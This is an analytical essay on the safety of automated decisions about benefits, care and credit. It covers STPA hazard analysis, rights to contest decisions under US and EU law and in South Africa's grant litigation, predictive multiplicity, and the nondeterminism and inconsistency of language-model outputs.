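Leveson concludes that safety is an emergent property, arising from how people, machines and their surroundings interact. Serious accidents have happened while every component worked as specified, so engineers who look only for failures will miss them. Many failures also create no hazard. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) quotes Leveson's summary that high reliability is "neither necessary nor sufficient for safety". In the home-care agency, software that crashed on one claim in ten would be unreliable, but it would do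 little harm if every crash sent the claim to a clinician who decided it the same day. Software that never crashed could still refuse 1,000 eligible people because it counted their relatives as carers.

She adds that the methods for making parts reliable sometimes conflict with those for making a system safe. Australia's aged-care tool may be an example, because the ban on overrides was meant to make its results consistent but also removed a check on its mistakes.

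Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, cite a model that American health services used to find patients in need of extra care. The developers used the cost of a patient's past treatment as a stand-in for how ill the patient was. Less is spent on Black patients than on white patients with equivalent conditions, so the model underestimated Black patients' needs, and would have done so even if it had predicted costs perfectly. The developers had looked for bias but missed it in their choice of what to predict.

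Kroll and colleagues argue that a model's benchmark scores for fairness or safety describe a component, and that good scores are necessary but don't prove the whole system is safe. Dobbe (2025), in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, likewise objects that policymakers mistake a model's reliability for safety. The criticism applies to the agent metrics, which Rabanser and colleagues present as measures of reliability with safety as one part.

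Leveson's history also weakens the argument from aviation for those metrics. Makers of commercial aircraft do give each component a reliability target, and she agrees that the approach has worked. But she attributes much of its success to designs that change slowly, which lets engineers learn from past accidents. When airlines adopted computerised cockpits and flight controls, accident rates on those aircraft rose and pilots began to make different kinds of mistakes. Benefits software can change overnight. After Missouri replaced its scoring algorithm for home care in 2024, years of experience with the old one were little help in predicting whom the new one would wrongly refuse.

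### A hazard analysis of the home-care agency

Leveson and John Thomas turned this theory into a method called System-Theoretic Process Analysis, or STPA, which engineers have used in aviation, nuclear power and spaceflight. Analysts repeat its four steps as the system changes.

The analysts first list the people with a stake in the system and what each of them could lose. A claimant could be injured or lose the ability to live at home, a relative could have to give up work, and the agency could waste public money. The analysts then look for hazards, assuming the worst plausible circumstances. One hazard is that an eligible person who cannot wash or eat alone has neither paid care nor anyone able to help.

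Looking for hazards directs attention to what the agency can control. It cannot stop a claimant's husband from falling ill, but it can ask about his health before relying on his help. Restating the hazard as a prohibition gives the first safety constraint: no eligible person who needs such help may be left without it.

Next, the analysts draw the control structure, a diagram of who or what controls what. A controller is any person, team or program that makes decisions. It acts on something below it and receives feedback about the result. In the agency, a policy team writes the scoring rules, the software applies them to each claim, and the decision determines whether a care provider visits the claimant. The caseworker's record is the software's only feedback about the claimant's life. The appeals office can reverse a refusal. If it reported the result only to the claimant, the diagram would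 have no arrow from the appeals office back to the policy team, and nobody who could change a faulty rule would learn about it.

The analysts look for unsafe control actions by asking how each action in the diagram could create a hazard. The action here is providing care, so they consider what would happen if a controller failed to provide it, provided it wrongly or at the wrong time, or stopped too soon or too late.

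| How the action goes wrong | Unsafe control action | Constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Missing | The software refuses an eligible claimant because an adult relative lives at the address, although the relative cannot help | The agency must not count a relative as a carer until someone has confirmed that the relative is able and willing to help |
| Incorrect | The software approves two visits a week for a person who needs help with medicine every day | Approved visits must cover every daily task the claimant cannot do alone |
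| Late | Approval comes six weeks after the claimant leaves hospital | Care must be in place on the day the claimant goes home |
| Stopped too soon | Care ends on a renewal date because nobody has carried out the reassessment | Existing care must continue until the agency has made a new decision |

**Loss scenarios.** Finally, the analysts ask why each unsafe action might happen. Every controller acts on an understanding of the situation, which STPA calls its process model, and accidents often occur when that model is wrong. The software's model counts a relative at the address as a carer, possibly because the interview form has no question about working hours or health. The caseworker may have noticed the relative's walking frame but had nowhere to record it. The remedies include a new question on the form and a monthly report from the appeals office to the policy team, neither of which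 involves changing the program's accuracy.

The analysis found the faulty rule without anyone having to appeal. But the example makes the method look good because it was written around a known fault, and real analysts would not have been told where to look.

### Trials with practitioners and real systems

Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2022), in *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm*, asked people in industry what they thought of STPA and an older method, Failure Mode and Effects Analysis (FMEA). In FMEA, a team lists what each part of a system should do and how it could fail. It scores each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection, multiplies the three scores, and deals first with the failures that have the highest products. This ranking can put a more severe harm below a milder one. For example, a severe but rare failure with scores of 10, 2 and 2 gets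 40, while a moderate one with three scores of 4 gets 64.

The researchers interviewed 30 practitioners from six companies between June and August 2022. All of the practitioners worked on the social and ethical risks of machine learning. The interviewer explained each method in about five minutes, using the example of a car tyre for FMEA and a new surgical technique for STPA, and then discussed it with the practitioner for ten minutes.

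The practitioners agreed that both methods would give structure to work that was often improvised. They found FMEA more familiar, but several noticed that it has no systematic way to consider how people interact with a model. They liked that STPA begins with stakeholders and what they could lose, but it was unfamiliar to most of them and would need more cooperation between teams. They weren't sure where to draw the boundary of a system, and one ethicist warned that a control diagram would replace social life with inadequate proxies. Many also doubted that their companies would make the effort, since managers judge product teams by what they launch.

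These are first impressions from people who had not used either method on a real project, and most of the companies were large technology firms rather than hospitals or benefits agencies. Rismani and colleagues point out that neither method can determine whether a system ought to exist. Better hazard analysis could make a program that guesses people's gender slightly safer, but it would not address the objections of people who oppose automating the task.

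Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, applied STPA to three systems. One warns doctors in the Netherlands that a premature baby may be developing sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Another, under development in Canada, sets insulin doses for people with diabetes. The third generates images for video storyboards. The researchers turned what they learned into a guideline called PHASE.

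The sepsis alert is nominally advice, but if a hospital requires its doctors to act on every alert, the software constrains their decisions and belongs above them in the diagram. The European court reasoned similarly about SCHUFA's credit scores. Under PHASE, analysts draw the control structure as it operates in each setting, because the same program can be advisory in one hospital and a controller in another.

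The case also shows how an audit of the model could miss a harm. Even if the alert passed tests of accuracy and fairness, a doctor who misread it or trusted it too much could still make the wrong diagnosis. The diagram helps analysts trace such a mistake to missing data, a weakness in the model, a misunderstanding by the doctor, or some combination. PHASE also adds a kind of loss scenario, seldom needed for older machines, in which developers retrain a model or extend its use faster than anyone updates the safeguards.

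The lead author carried out all three analyses and checked the hazards against published research and experts' views. This is reasonable evidence that the method can be applied to machine learning, but it doesn't show that the analyses prevented any harm or found more hazards than a method that takes less work would have.

Dobbe's main public-sector example is the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of fraud. Many fell deep into debt and had to sell their homes or cars. The Dutch Data Protection Authority found in 2020 that officials had used a risk classification system. That year, a court in The Hague struck down SyRI, a government scheme that used profiling to detect fraud, because it violated the European Convention on Human Rights.

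Dobbe examines the scandal using four conditions that any controller must meet: a goal that includes the safety constraints, the power to act, a way to observe the state of the system, and an adequate model of what it controls. In his account, the Dutch authorities had the power to act but failed to meet the other three conditions. They relied on illegitimate inputs, had no model of how an accusation would affect a family, and had set no safeguards. If they had included the families' finances and health in their model of the process, he argues, they would have recognised a false accusation as a hazard and provided a proper way to dispute it.

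Dobbe's description of what was missing is convincing, but it came after the scandal, when the losses were already known. Officials in a hurry to catch fraud might have drawn the diagram and listed as losses only the money fraudsters could take.

### Whether the probabilities are any use

Both versions start from harm but treat its probability differently. Varshney and Alemzadeh keep the average that developers minimise and add protection against what it leaves out. They consider epistemic uncertainty a minor problem where a system has huge numbers of varied cases to learn from. Advocates of system safety think such calculations often mislead. Kroll and colleagues criticise engineers who multiply the small failure probabilities of individual components, often supplied by the manufacturers, and then ignore the tiny result. The components may fail together, and the manufacturers' figures apply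 only if the components are properly maintained. Dobbe objects that an objective function combines many dangerous situations into one number without describing any of them.

Some decision theorists would reply that the calculation can include the chance that the analysis is mistaken. Suppose the builder of the unsinkable ship calculates a one-in-a-million chance of sinking, but there is a 1 per cent chance that the analysis is wrong and the true figure is one in 1,000. The overall chance is then about one in 91,000, eleven times the builder's figure, and lifeboats look like better value. Hansson doubts that anyone can make this correction accurately. Both the 1 per cent and the one in 1,000 are guesses, and almost the whole answer depends on them.

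Leveson's objection is mostly about timing. She cites an estimate that engineers make 70 to 90 per cent of the decisions that affect safety in the earliest stages of a project, when there are usually no figures. She thinks rough judgements of likelihood are enough at that point, though she accepts that numbers would help to rank the hazards. The two sides therefore disagree less than their language suggests. A benefits agency, for example, has no failure rates for a rule it has not yet introduced, but once it has decided 100,000 claims, it can audit a sample and estimate how often the rule does harm, at least for common kinds of claimant.

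The agency will need such estimates even if it prefers constraints. "No eligible person who needs help may be left without it" is a good instruction to designers, but any large agency will sometimes violate it, and it has to count the violations to know whether they happen once or a thousand times a year.

### The labour and the analysts

In *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025) say that STPA, a method of hazard analysis, is largely confined to fields such as aviation because it takes so much time and expertise. They propose using language models for part of the work, and tried this on an app that recommends hiking trails. With help from GPT-4o, they identified 20 groups of stakeholders, 145 losses and 1,159 hazards, then merged the hazards into 50 under human supervision. Analysing all the losses for hazards took a few minutes and cost less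 than two dollars. Some of the results were both surprising and useful, such as the hazard that the app could send walkers into ecologically sensitive areas.

The model also suggested 10 to 15 safeguards for each hazard, which would come to 500 to 750 for 50 hazards. Hong and colleagues worked through three of the hazards. A language model makes the lists easy to produce, but people still have to decide which entries matter, which was always the part that needed expertise. Newer models may write better lists without changing this. Hong and colleagues also did not compare their list of hazards with harms that such apps have caused, so nobody knows how complete it was.

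The harder problem is that the outcome depends on who does the analysis. Practitioners in the 2022 interviews said that the people taking part determine which risks count, and that finding others with the right knowledge takes time their companies are reluctant to give. In the PHASE guideline, Rismani and colleagues acknowledge that analysts' values affect the result and that careless analysts can leave out social factors. They recommend that several analysts with different backgrounds analyze the same system and compare their lists.

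A list of properties also reflects the values of those who wrote it. An advantage of STPA is that it starts with a written list of losses, so an outsider reading the analysis can see what is missing. At the home-care agency, officials might list injury and wasted money but overlook the daughter who gives up her job because her parent was refused a carer. Claimants and their families would be more likely to think of her, if the agency chose to invite them to contribute and to publish the list.

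## The case for the right to contest a decision

When an agency measures properties or analyses hazards, its own staff look for the faults, and claimants take part only if invited. Another view holds that a decision about a person is safe only if that person can learn of it, understand it, challenge it and have it corrected. The home-care agency might test its software for months and miss the rule about adult relatives, but a woman whose frail husband has been counted as her carer knows at once that something is wrong.

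### Software that makes rules and applies them

Under American law, a government agency that decides about one person owes that person due process, which means notice and a chance to be heard. An agency that makes a general rule usually has to let the public comment first. Danielle Citron, in *Technological Due Process* (2008), argued that automated systems escape both requirements. Programmers alter rules when they translate them into code, so they make policy without public comment, and the software then applies it to individuals with little explanation.

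Colorado's benefits system was one of her main examples. It imposed income and asset limits on breast cancer patients that state and federal law did not allow, and it asked people applying for food stamps whether they were beggars. It kept no record of the rules it applied in each case, so a claimant could not find out which rule had gone wrong. Systems in California and Texas ended people's benefits without telling them beforehand.

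A hearing may not correct this. The hearing officer may assume that the computer is right, a tendency called automation bias, and the law normally disqualifies officers only for personal ties to someone in the case. An expert could explain the code, but Citron expected courts to refuse to provide one because experts are expensive. Under *Mathews v. Eldridge*, a 1976 Supreme Court case, judges weigh the claimant's interest and the likely gain in accuracy against the cost to the government.

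She replied that the courts were counting the costs of a whole repair and the benefits of a single case. Write $F$ for the expert's fee, $p$ for the chance of finding a fault, $b$ for the value of a corrected decision to one person, and $n$ for the number of people the fault would affect. A court that looks at one claimant asks whether $pb > F$, when it should ask whether

$$p\,n\,b > F$$

If an expert charges 50,000 dollars to examine a system and has a 5 per cent chance of finding a fault, a claimant with 10,000 dollars' worth of care at stake can expect a benefit of 500 dollars. If the fault would affect 200 such people, the expected benefit is 100,000 dollars and the expert is worth hiring. Once programmers have corrected the code, using it again costs almost nothing. Extra hearings for suspended school pupils, which the Supreme Court refused to require in 1975, are different because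 the school would pay for each one.

The weak point is that a judge has to guess both $p$ and $n$ before the expert has looked. If an agency logged the rule behind each decision, it could at least count how many other people the disputed rule had affected.

### When the decision rests on a prediction

Citron dealt largely with software that applies written rules, where a claimant can show that the program got the rule or the facts wrong. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) criticises systems that make decisions about people by using machine learning to predict their futures. One example is COMPAS, which American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend.

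They argue that developers sell such systems as accurate, fair and efficient, but that a recurring set of flaws cancels those benefits and is hard to fix with better technology. Some are familiar engineering problems, such as distribution shift and using a convenient stand-in for what the developers care about. Another is that a good prediction need not lead to a good decision. A judge who knows that a defendant is likely to miss a court date, for example, still doesn't know whether jail or a text message would be the better response.

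An agency that automates decisions to save staff time has to spend much of that time again if it gives everyone a proper chance to object. An efficiency claim is therefore misleading if it leaves out the time staff spend on appeals.

Wang and colleagues conclude that people should treat any such system as illegitimate unless its developer can explain how it avoids the flaws. In the 2024 journal version, they instead say that the flaws cause predictive optimisation "to fail on its own terms". This claim is easier to defend because it can be tested against developers' own promises, without a theory of what makes a decision legitimate.

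Predictions are also harder to contest than rules. A claimant whose age is wrong in the file can produce a birth certificate, but a borrower refused a loan because software predicts she will default cannot prove that she would have repaid. She can only correct the facts behind the prediction or object to being judged by one. But loan officers and judges make predictions too, and a presumption against the software does harm wherever their predictions are worse than the software's.

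### Notice, reasons, review and remedy

The right to contest a decision consists of four entitlements, and a system can provide some without the others. Each imposes requirements on the system's design.

| Entitlement | What the person can expect | What the system needs | How it can turn out empty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | To learn of the decision, and of the software's part in it, in time to respond | A message for every adverse decision, sent by a route the person uses | The letter arrives after the care has stopped |
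| Reasons | To know which facts and which rule produced the result | A log of each fact, who entered it and each rule applied | A stock phrase such as "criteria not met" |
| Human review | To have someone reconsider the case, including new evidence | A reviewer with the log, enough time and the authority to change the result | The reviewer runs the same program again |
| Remedy | To have the decision reversed and any loss made good | A way to restart payments and to find other decisions with the same fault | The person wins but no money arrives |

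Contesting a decision requires more than a log of the software's inputs. Citron points out that caseworkers fit claimants' stories into the categories on the screen, and that whatever does not fit is lost. A reviewer therefore cannot consider those facts later. She would have systems log the rules applied at every step, who entered each fact, and how that person assessed it.

The reasons must also come from the rule used to make the decision. Suppose a separate program writes the home-care agency's letters and picks the most plausible explanation. The woman with the frail husband might read that her needs are too slight, and then use her appeal to prove that she cannot wash alone, even though nobody had doubted it.

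Simpler models make decisions easier to contest. Veale, Van Kleek and Binns (2018), in *Fairness and Accountability Design Needs for Algorithmic Support*, interviewed 27 people who worked on machine learning for public bodies in five countries. Staff at two tax agencies could have built neural networks but often chose models they could explain. A contractor working for a police force agreed with the force on a target accuracy of about 75 per cent and cut the number of variables from 18,000 to eight. The staff and the contractor wanted to win over managers and colleagues rather than inform taxpayers or suspects, but a model that a manager can follow is also easier to explain to the person it affects.

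Citron proposes teaching reviewers about automation bias and requiring them to state in writing which of the computer's findings they relied on. Neither measure would help a reviewer who has no power to change the result.

### What European and American law provides

Article 22 of the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. An organisation may make such a decision only if a contract requires it, a law authorises it or the person has explicitly consented. If the basis is a contract or consent, the person can ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Article 15 adds a right to meaningful information about the logic involved.

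The SCHUFA ruling of 2023 closed a gap in these rights by treating a credit score as a decision. If the court had treated only the bank's rejection as a decision, a rejected applicant would have had to ask the bank for an explanation, and the bank did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. SCHUFA knew, but could have replied that it had decided nothing. The judges also read Article 22 as a prohibition, so an organisation must comply with it even if nobody complains.

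In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the same court considered what counts as an explanation. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract worth about 10 euros a month after an automated credit check. The court held that she was entitled to learn, in terms she could understand, the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step would be enough. It might be enough to show her how the result would have changed if her data had been different. A company that wants to protect a trade secret must give the information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see.

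With an explanation of that kind, such as "You would have been approved if no other adult lived at your address", the home-care claimant would know exactly what to dispute, but not whether the agency was entitled to use such a rule.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act applies to some decisions that Article 22 does not cover, because it applies even when a person makes the final decision using the output of a high-risk system. The affected person can ask for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision, but Article 86 gives them no right to human review or a remedy.

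American credit law also concentrates on notice and reasons. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its Regulation B, a lender that rejects an application must generally notify the applicant within 30 days and either give the specific main reasons or explain how to obtain them. A low score does not count as a specific reason. The applicant can dispute errors in her credit report under a separate law, but neither law entitles her to have a person reconsider the loan. In November 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which writes the regulation, proposed changes to its rules on discrimination but not to the duty to give reasons.

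### South Africa's relief grant

South Africa introduced the Social Relief of Distress grant in May 2020 for adults aged 18 to 59 who could not support themselves. It now pays 370 rand a month, about 23 US dollars. Under regulations issued in April 2022, people could apply only online, and software checked their income against government databases and bank records. If the two conflicted, the bank records took precedence.

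The software could treat any deposit as income, even a loan or money held for someone else, according to Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026). Applicants could appeal but could not submit new evidence, so someone refused because a neighbour had repaid them a loan could not show what the payment was for.

The Institute for Economic Justice and #PayTheGrants took the government to court. In *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development*, Judge Leonard Twala (2025) recorded that approvals fell from 10.9 million in March 2022 to 5.6 million in April. The same regulations set a stricter income limit, so the figures do not show how much of the fall the automated checks caused. The government's lawyers conceded that the appeal process did not allow further evidence.

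Twala ruled against the online-only rule, the bank and database checks, and the appeal process. Daily Maverick's *SRD grant system design has ‘ulterior purpose’ to exclude people* (2026) reports that he also found officials had used procedural barriers to stay within budget. The 2024/25 budget was enough for about 8 million people, while the government accepted that up to 18.3 million might qualify, according to Sowetan's *Why government is challenging ruling on ‘exclusionary’ SRD grant* (2026). Better appeals alone cannot close that gap, because the money would run out if every eligible person appealed and won.

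The government appealed instead of carrying out the orders, and the Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case on 25 August 2026. *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal* (Roberts, 2026) describes the arguments. Counsel for the social development department said that rejected applicants receive reasons and can correct the relevant database, and that staff could never replace a system that reaches 15 million people a month. Counsel for the two organisations said that the databases may wrongly exclude up to 33 per cent of applicants, and that officials refuse 99 per cent of about a million appeals a month.

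Those figures come from a lawyer and are not findings. Even if the 99 per cent is accurate, it does not show whether the refusals were right or wrong. An appeal that repeats the same check on the same data will usually give the same answer.

The Global Center on AI Governance, which joined the case to advise the court, argued that automated decisions about survival support require "individualised, intelligible reasons". *Judges Grill Treasury On SRD Grant* (Damons, 2026) reports that the judges questioned whether people too poor to own a phone should have to apply online. The judges have reserved judgment. allAfrica's *Decision On Basic Income Support Delayed Until Court Ruling On SRD Grant* reports that the department has since told Parliament it cannot complete its plans for a permanent basic income until they rule.

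According to the Institute for Economic Justice, 10 to 15 per cent of approved applicants go unpaid each month (SABC News, *SRD grant legal battle heads to Supreme Court of Appeal*, 2026). The entitlement these applicants lack is a remedy.

### What affected people ask for

In *People can change, and patterns can be broken*, Bosri, Lorimer and colleagues (2026) surveyed 777 people in the United States between April and August 2025. Each participant considered one imaginary case, about health insurance, hiring, a prison sentence or a mortgage, and rated how acceptable it would be for a person or an automated system to decide. In three of the four cases, participants significantly preferred a person. They valued human judgement and the ability to consider circumstances missing from the data, though they also worried about human bias and saw automation as efficient.

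The survey provides little evidence about appeals. The researchers did not know which participants had ever faced an automated decision, and people can prefer a human decision-maker without wanting to challenge a machine's decision.

The South African court papers are more specific, although lawyers drafted them. #PayTheGrants, which organises working-class communities, wanted people to be able to apply at the agency's offices as well as online, submit new evidence on appeal, and receive the money once approved. It also wanted the court to strike out the bank checks. If the court would not, it wanted the agency to repair them and ignore their results in the meantime.

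### Who has to complain, and what complaints miss

The most serious practical objection is that a right to contest decisions leaves the work of correcting mistakes to the people least able to do it. A claimant who is ill, poor or unable to read the letter must notice the mistake, find the form and argue the case. Some people never receive a decision they could appeal. The South African organisations say online-only applications shut out about 14 per cent of eligible people.

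How many people a successful appeal helps depends on what the agency does next. Suppose 100 of the home-care agency's 1,000 wrongly refused claimants appeal, and all 100 win. If the agency corrects only their cases, the other 900 remain without care. If a single faulty rule caused all the refusals and the agency rechecks everyone it affected, one successful appeal can help all 1,000. This doesn't work for scattered errors, such as those made by tired caseworkers, because no common rule caused them. Organisations can also sue on behalf of people who cannot, as they did in South Africa. Citron's proposals include testing software on invented cases before release, so claimants don't have to do anything.

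Agencies and lenders also worry that people will use the reasons to game the system. An applicant who learns that bank deposits count against her may ask for cash instead, and a broker who collected enough refusal letters could work out much of a secret rule. But some reasons encourage what a lender wants, such as paying off an overdue debt. People also adapt to rules when they aren't given official reasons. Counsel in the South African case argued that counting occasional gifts as income encourages people to go hungry so that they still qualify. Withholding reasons would make this flaw in the rule harder to find.

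A deeper objection is that a fair procedure can still lead to an unsafe outcome. An agency can give notice, reasons and a careful hearing, and still leave someone without care because the rules are harsh. People also rarely appeal decisions they like. A borrower will not contest the approval of a loan she cannot afford, so appeals reveal wrongful refusals but miss dangerous approvals. Citron noticed the opposite bias in the US no-fly list. Officials would study the software if it let a terrorist through, but probably not if it stopped a four-year-old.

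Whether a right to contest a decision prevents harm depends partly on timing. American courts require a hearing before an agency ends someone's Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. A claimant who keeps her care until the hearing is over may never suffer the harm, while one who loses it first and wins a year later has already gone without. An agency can design its process so that the hearing comes first, though whether hearings and reviewers catch enough mistakes is a separate question.

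The objection also assumes that everyone knows what a safe outcome would be. Veale and colleagues note that people in a cockpit agree on the goal and largely on how to reach it, but that such agreement is rare in public policy. Where officials and care providers disagree about who needs help at home, as in Missouri, an appeal is one of the few chances for a person who was refused help to give evidence.

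## Whether consistent operation makes decisions safer

An appeal corrects one decision at a time, so two people with the same needs can still get different results. Automation is meant to prevent this, but it can be inconsistent in three ways. The home-care agency might run the same record through its software twice and get two answers. It might get different answers for two records that differ only in something irrelevant, such as the caseworker's spelling. Or, when it bought the software, it might have chosen between two equally accurate models, one of which would have approved a claimant the other would have refused. These problems need different tests, and solving one doesn't solve the others.

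### Equally accurate models that disagree

The problem of choosing between such models is called predictive multiplicity. Marx, Calmon and Ustun (2019), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, start with a baseline model $h_0$, normally the most accurate one available. They then consider the set $S_\epsilon$ of all models of the same type whose error rate is at most $\epsilon$ higher. *Ambiguity* is the share of people whose prediction at least one of these models would change. *Discrepancy* is the largest share of predictions that could change if the agency replaced the baseline with any single model from the set. For $n$ people,

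$$\text{ambiguity}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_{h\in S_\epsilon}\mathbf{1}[h(x_i)\neq h_0(x_i)]$$

$$\text{discrepancy}=\max_{h\in S_\epsilon}\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}[h(x_i)\neq h_0(x_i)]$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\dots]$ is 1 if the two models disagree about person $i$ and 0 if they agree. Suppose three models each decide ten claims and each makes one mistake:

| | Claimant 1 | Claimant 2 | Claimant 3 | Claimants 4 to 10 |
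|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Wrong | Right | Right | Right |
| Model B | Right | Wrong | Right | Right |
| Model C | Right | Right | Wrong | Right |

All three models are 90 per cent accurate. Switching from the baseline to model B changes the decisions on claimants 1 and 2, and switching to model C changes those on claimants 1 and 3. Either switch changes two of the ten decisions, so discrepancy is 20 per cent. Three of the ten claimants would get a different decision from at least one of the other models, so ambiguity is 30 per cent.

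Marx and colleagues prove that discrepancy cannot exceed twice the baseline's error rate plus $\epsilon$. If the home-care agency, which is wrong on 1 per cent of claims, switched to an equally accurate model, at most 2,000 of its 100,000 decisions would change. Ambiguity can be much higher because each alternative model may be wrong about different people. On data about the reoffending tool COMPAS, they found a model that was only 1 per cent less accurate than the best one but contradicted it on more than 17 per cent of people. The choice of model affected the predictions for 44 per cent of people. *Rashomon Capacity* (2022) compared 100 models with similar losses and found conflicts on 38 per cent of the COMPAS cases and 50 per cent of those in an education dataset.

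Repeated runs of one model would not reveal these conflicts. An agency that looked for them could have the software abstain whenever a competing model disagreed, but *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) points out that the abstention rate would then equal the ambiguity. With ambiguity as high as 44 per cent, staff would decide almost half the cases. Marx and colleagues propose instead that developers report both measures alongside the error rate, and that people be able to contest predictions about them that depend on the choice of model.

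### Why a language model can change its answer

A program that applies fixed rules to the same record normally gives the same result every time. A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, choosing each from a list of probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At zero, the model always takes the most probable token, so the same question should produce the same answer. But when the AI company Thinking Machines Lab put one question to a large open model 1,000 times at temperature zero, it got 80 different answers.

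Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces the differences to rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the result. For example, a program can evaluate $(0.1 + 10^{20}) - 10^{20}$ as 0 but $0.1 + (10^{20} - 10^{20})$ as 0.1. A server processes many customers' requests in batches, and the batch size affects the order of addition. The model can therefore give the same claim slightly different probabilities at busy and quiet hours. This changes the output only when two tokens are almost equally likely, but once one token differs, everything after it can change too. The 1,000 answers, about the physicist Richard Feynman, were identical for 102 tokens. Then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

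The company rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer affected their order, and all 1,000 answers came out the same. In a speed test on a smaller model, the change increased processing time from 26 seconds to 42. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a similar mode in SGLang, a program for running language models.

Hardware can also change a model's answers. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested four models at temperature zero on 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size. The accuracy of one small reasoning model on competition mathematics had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across the 12 set-ups. Calculating with 32-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones removed nearly all the variation. An agency that rents a model from a supplier usually doesn't control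 the chips, the batch size or the number format.

### What the safeguards leave unsolved

The simplest safeguard, though easily overlooked, is to fix the version of the model and record it with every decision. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) requested the "latest" version of a model that grades answers, and did not record which version it used in its main tests. A follow-up with five repeated passes did record the version, which never changed, but about 3 per cent of the verdicts on one set of answers still changed at least once.

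All those changes occurred where the model's average probability was within 0.1 of one half. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) likewise found that computational variation hardly affects tokens with probabilities near 0 or 1 but matters for those between 0.2 and 0.8. Deterministic computation would make each borderline claimant's result repeatable, but it would hide that the case was borderline. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) argues against forcing determinism at all. An agency could use a deterministic model for real decisions and vary the conditions in testing to find the claims that a person should check.

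Another option is to run the software several times and take a vote. If each run is independent and right with probability $p$, the majority of three runs is right with probability

$$p^3+3p^2(1-p)$$

If the software gets a claim right 90 per cent of the time, the vote raises this to 97 per cent. If it gets a claim right only 30 per cent of the time, the vote lowers this to 22 per cent. Voting therefore makes the software more consistent on both claims but less accurate on the second.

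After an update, developers can run a regression test, in which they put a fixed set of old cases through the new version and examine every decision that changed. Khatchadourian (2026), in *Replayable Financial Agents*, recommends changing one component at a time and specifying beforehand which decisions may change, and warns against comparing systems tested with different numbers of runs. Software that gives one answer 90 per cent of the time and another 10 per cent of the time will give the same answer in all of three runs 73 per cent of the time, but in all of eight runs only 43 per cent. A regression test cannot determine whether a changed decision is better. If the home-care agency corrected its rule about adult relatives, the test ought to show many changes.

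### The same case, asked again

When asked the same medical question twice, language models usually give the same advice, but the exceptions can be serious. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* tested three models twice on 150 questions about breathing problems. ChatGPT-5.5 gave clinically consistent answers to 94 per cent of the questions, Gemini 3.5 Flash to 89 per cent and Grok 4.1 to 85 per cent. Their advice on how urgently the patient needed care differed seriously in two, five and eight cases respectively. In *Large language models for late-life depression*, which compared 30 pairs of answers per model, the consistency figures were 90 per cent for ChatGPT, 83 per cent for Gemini and 73 per cent for the Chinese model Doubao. With so few pairs, the ranking of these models is uncertain.

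A respectable average score can hide large differences between a model's answers to the same question. *Development of a Framework for Evaluating Large Language Model Safety and Reliability* describes a test in which models answered 54 medical cases three times each. GPT-5.1's average score was in the middle of the group, but its scores were by far the least reproducible, differing by 11 points out of a possible 15 on one case.

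*Evaluating the accuracy of ChatGPT model versions for giving care-seeking advice* provides the clearest evidence that consistency and accuracy are separate. Each model in the study answered 45 cases ten times.

| Result over ten trials | GPT-3.5 Turbo (older) | o4-mini-high (newer) |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 18 cases | 21 cases |
| Sometimes right | 5 cases | 20 cases |
| Never right | 22 cases | 4 cases |

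The older model was more consistent because it was wrong every time on almost half the cases. *ALLMTS* (2026) tested ways of using a language model for triage, the sorting of patients by urgency, on 50 scenarios run ten times each. Consistency and accuracy diverged there too, though less sharply. A version that carried out a written guideline scored 0.974 for consistency, and one that just read the guideline scored 0.970. But the first was right on every run in 47 scenarios and the second in only 43, and the second was wrong all ten times on one scenario.

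Studies in finance have mostly tested office work around decisions. Khatchadourian and Franco (2025), in *LLM Output Drift*, ran five models a total of 480 times on questions about bank filings, client summaries and database queries. At temperature zero, two small models produced identical text every time, while the largest did so in 12.5 per cent of runs. Their conclusion that only the small models are fit for all regulated tasks is too strong, because their measure counts any change of wording as a failure, even if the facts and the conclusion stay the same.

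Khatchadourian's later study used a task closer to a real decision, in which models had to escalate, dismiss or investigate made-up alerts about suspicious transactions. For each of the 50 cases, one small model made the same decision in all eight runs, while five larger models made the same decision in every run for 68 to 86 per cent of their cases. Another small model, Granite, was also perfectly consistent, but it never looked up a customer or checked a sanctions list. Some of this consistency may also be artificial, because the test software recorded "investigate" whenever it could not read a model's answer.

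### The same case in different words

Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sense and Sensitivity*, compared five language models with ten physicians. They altered medical cases by changing or removing the patient's gender, or by making the patient sound more emotional or more unsure. For each version, the models and physicians judged whether the patient could stay at home, should see a clinician, or needed a test or referral. Each model answered three times, and its majority answer counted.

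With the original wording, GPT-4o agreed with the physicians' majority view 91.7 per cent of the time, slightly more often than individual physicians did. When the patient's language became more colourful, its accuracy fell by 10 percentage points, and the accuracy of another model, Qwen2.5-32B, fell by 16. The vote over three runs did not prevent this, because the wording pushed all the runs in the same direction.

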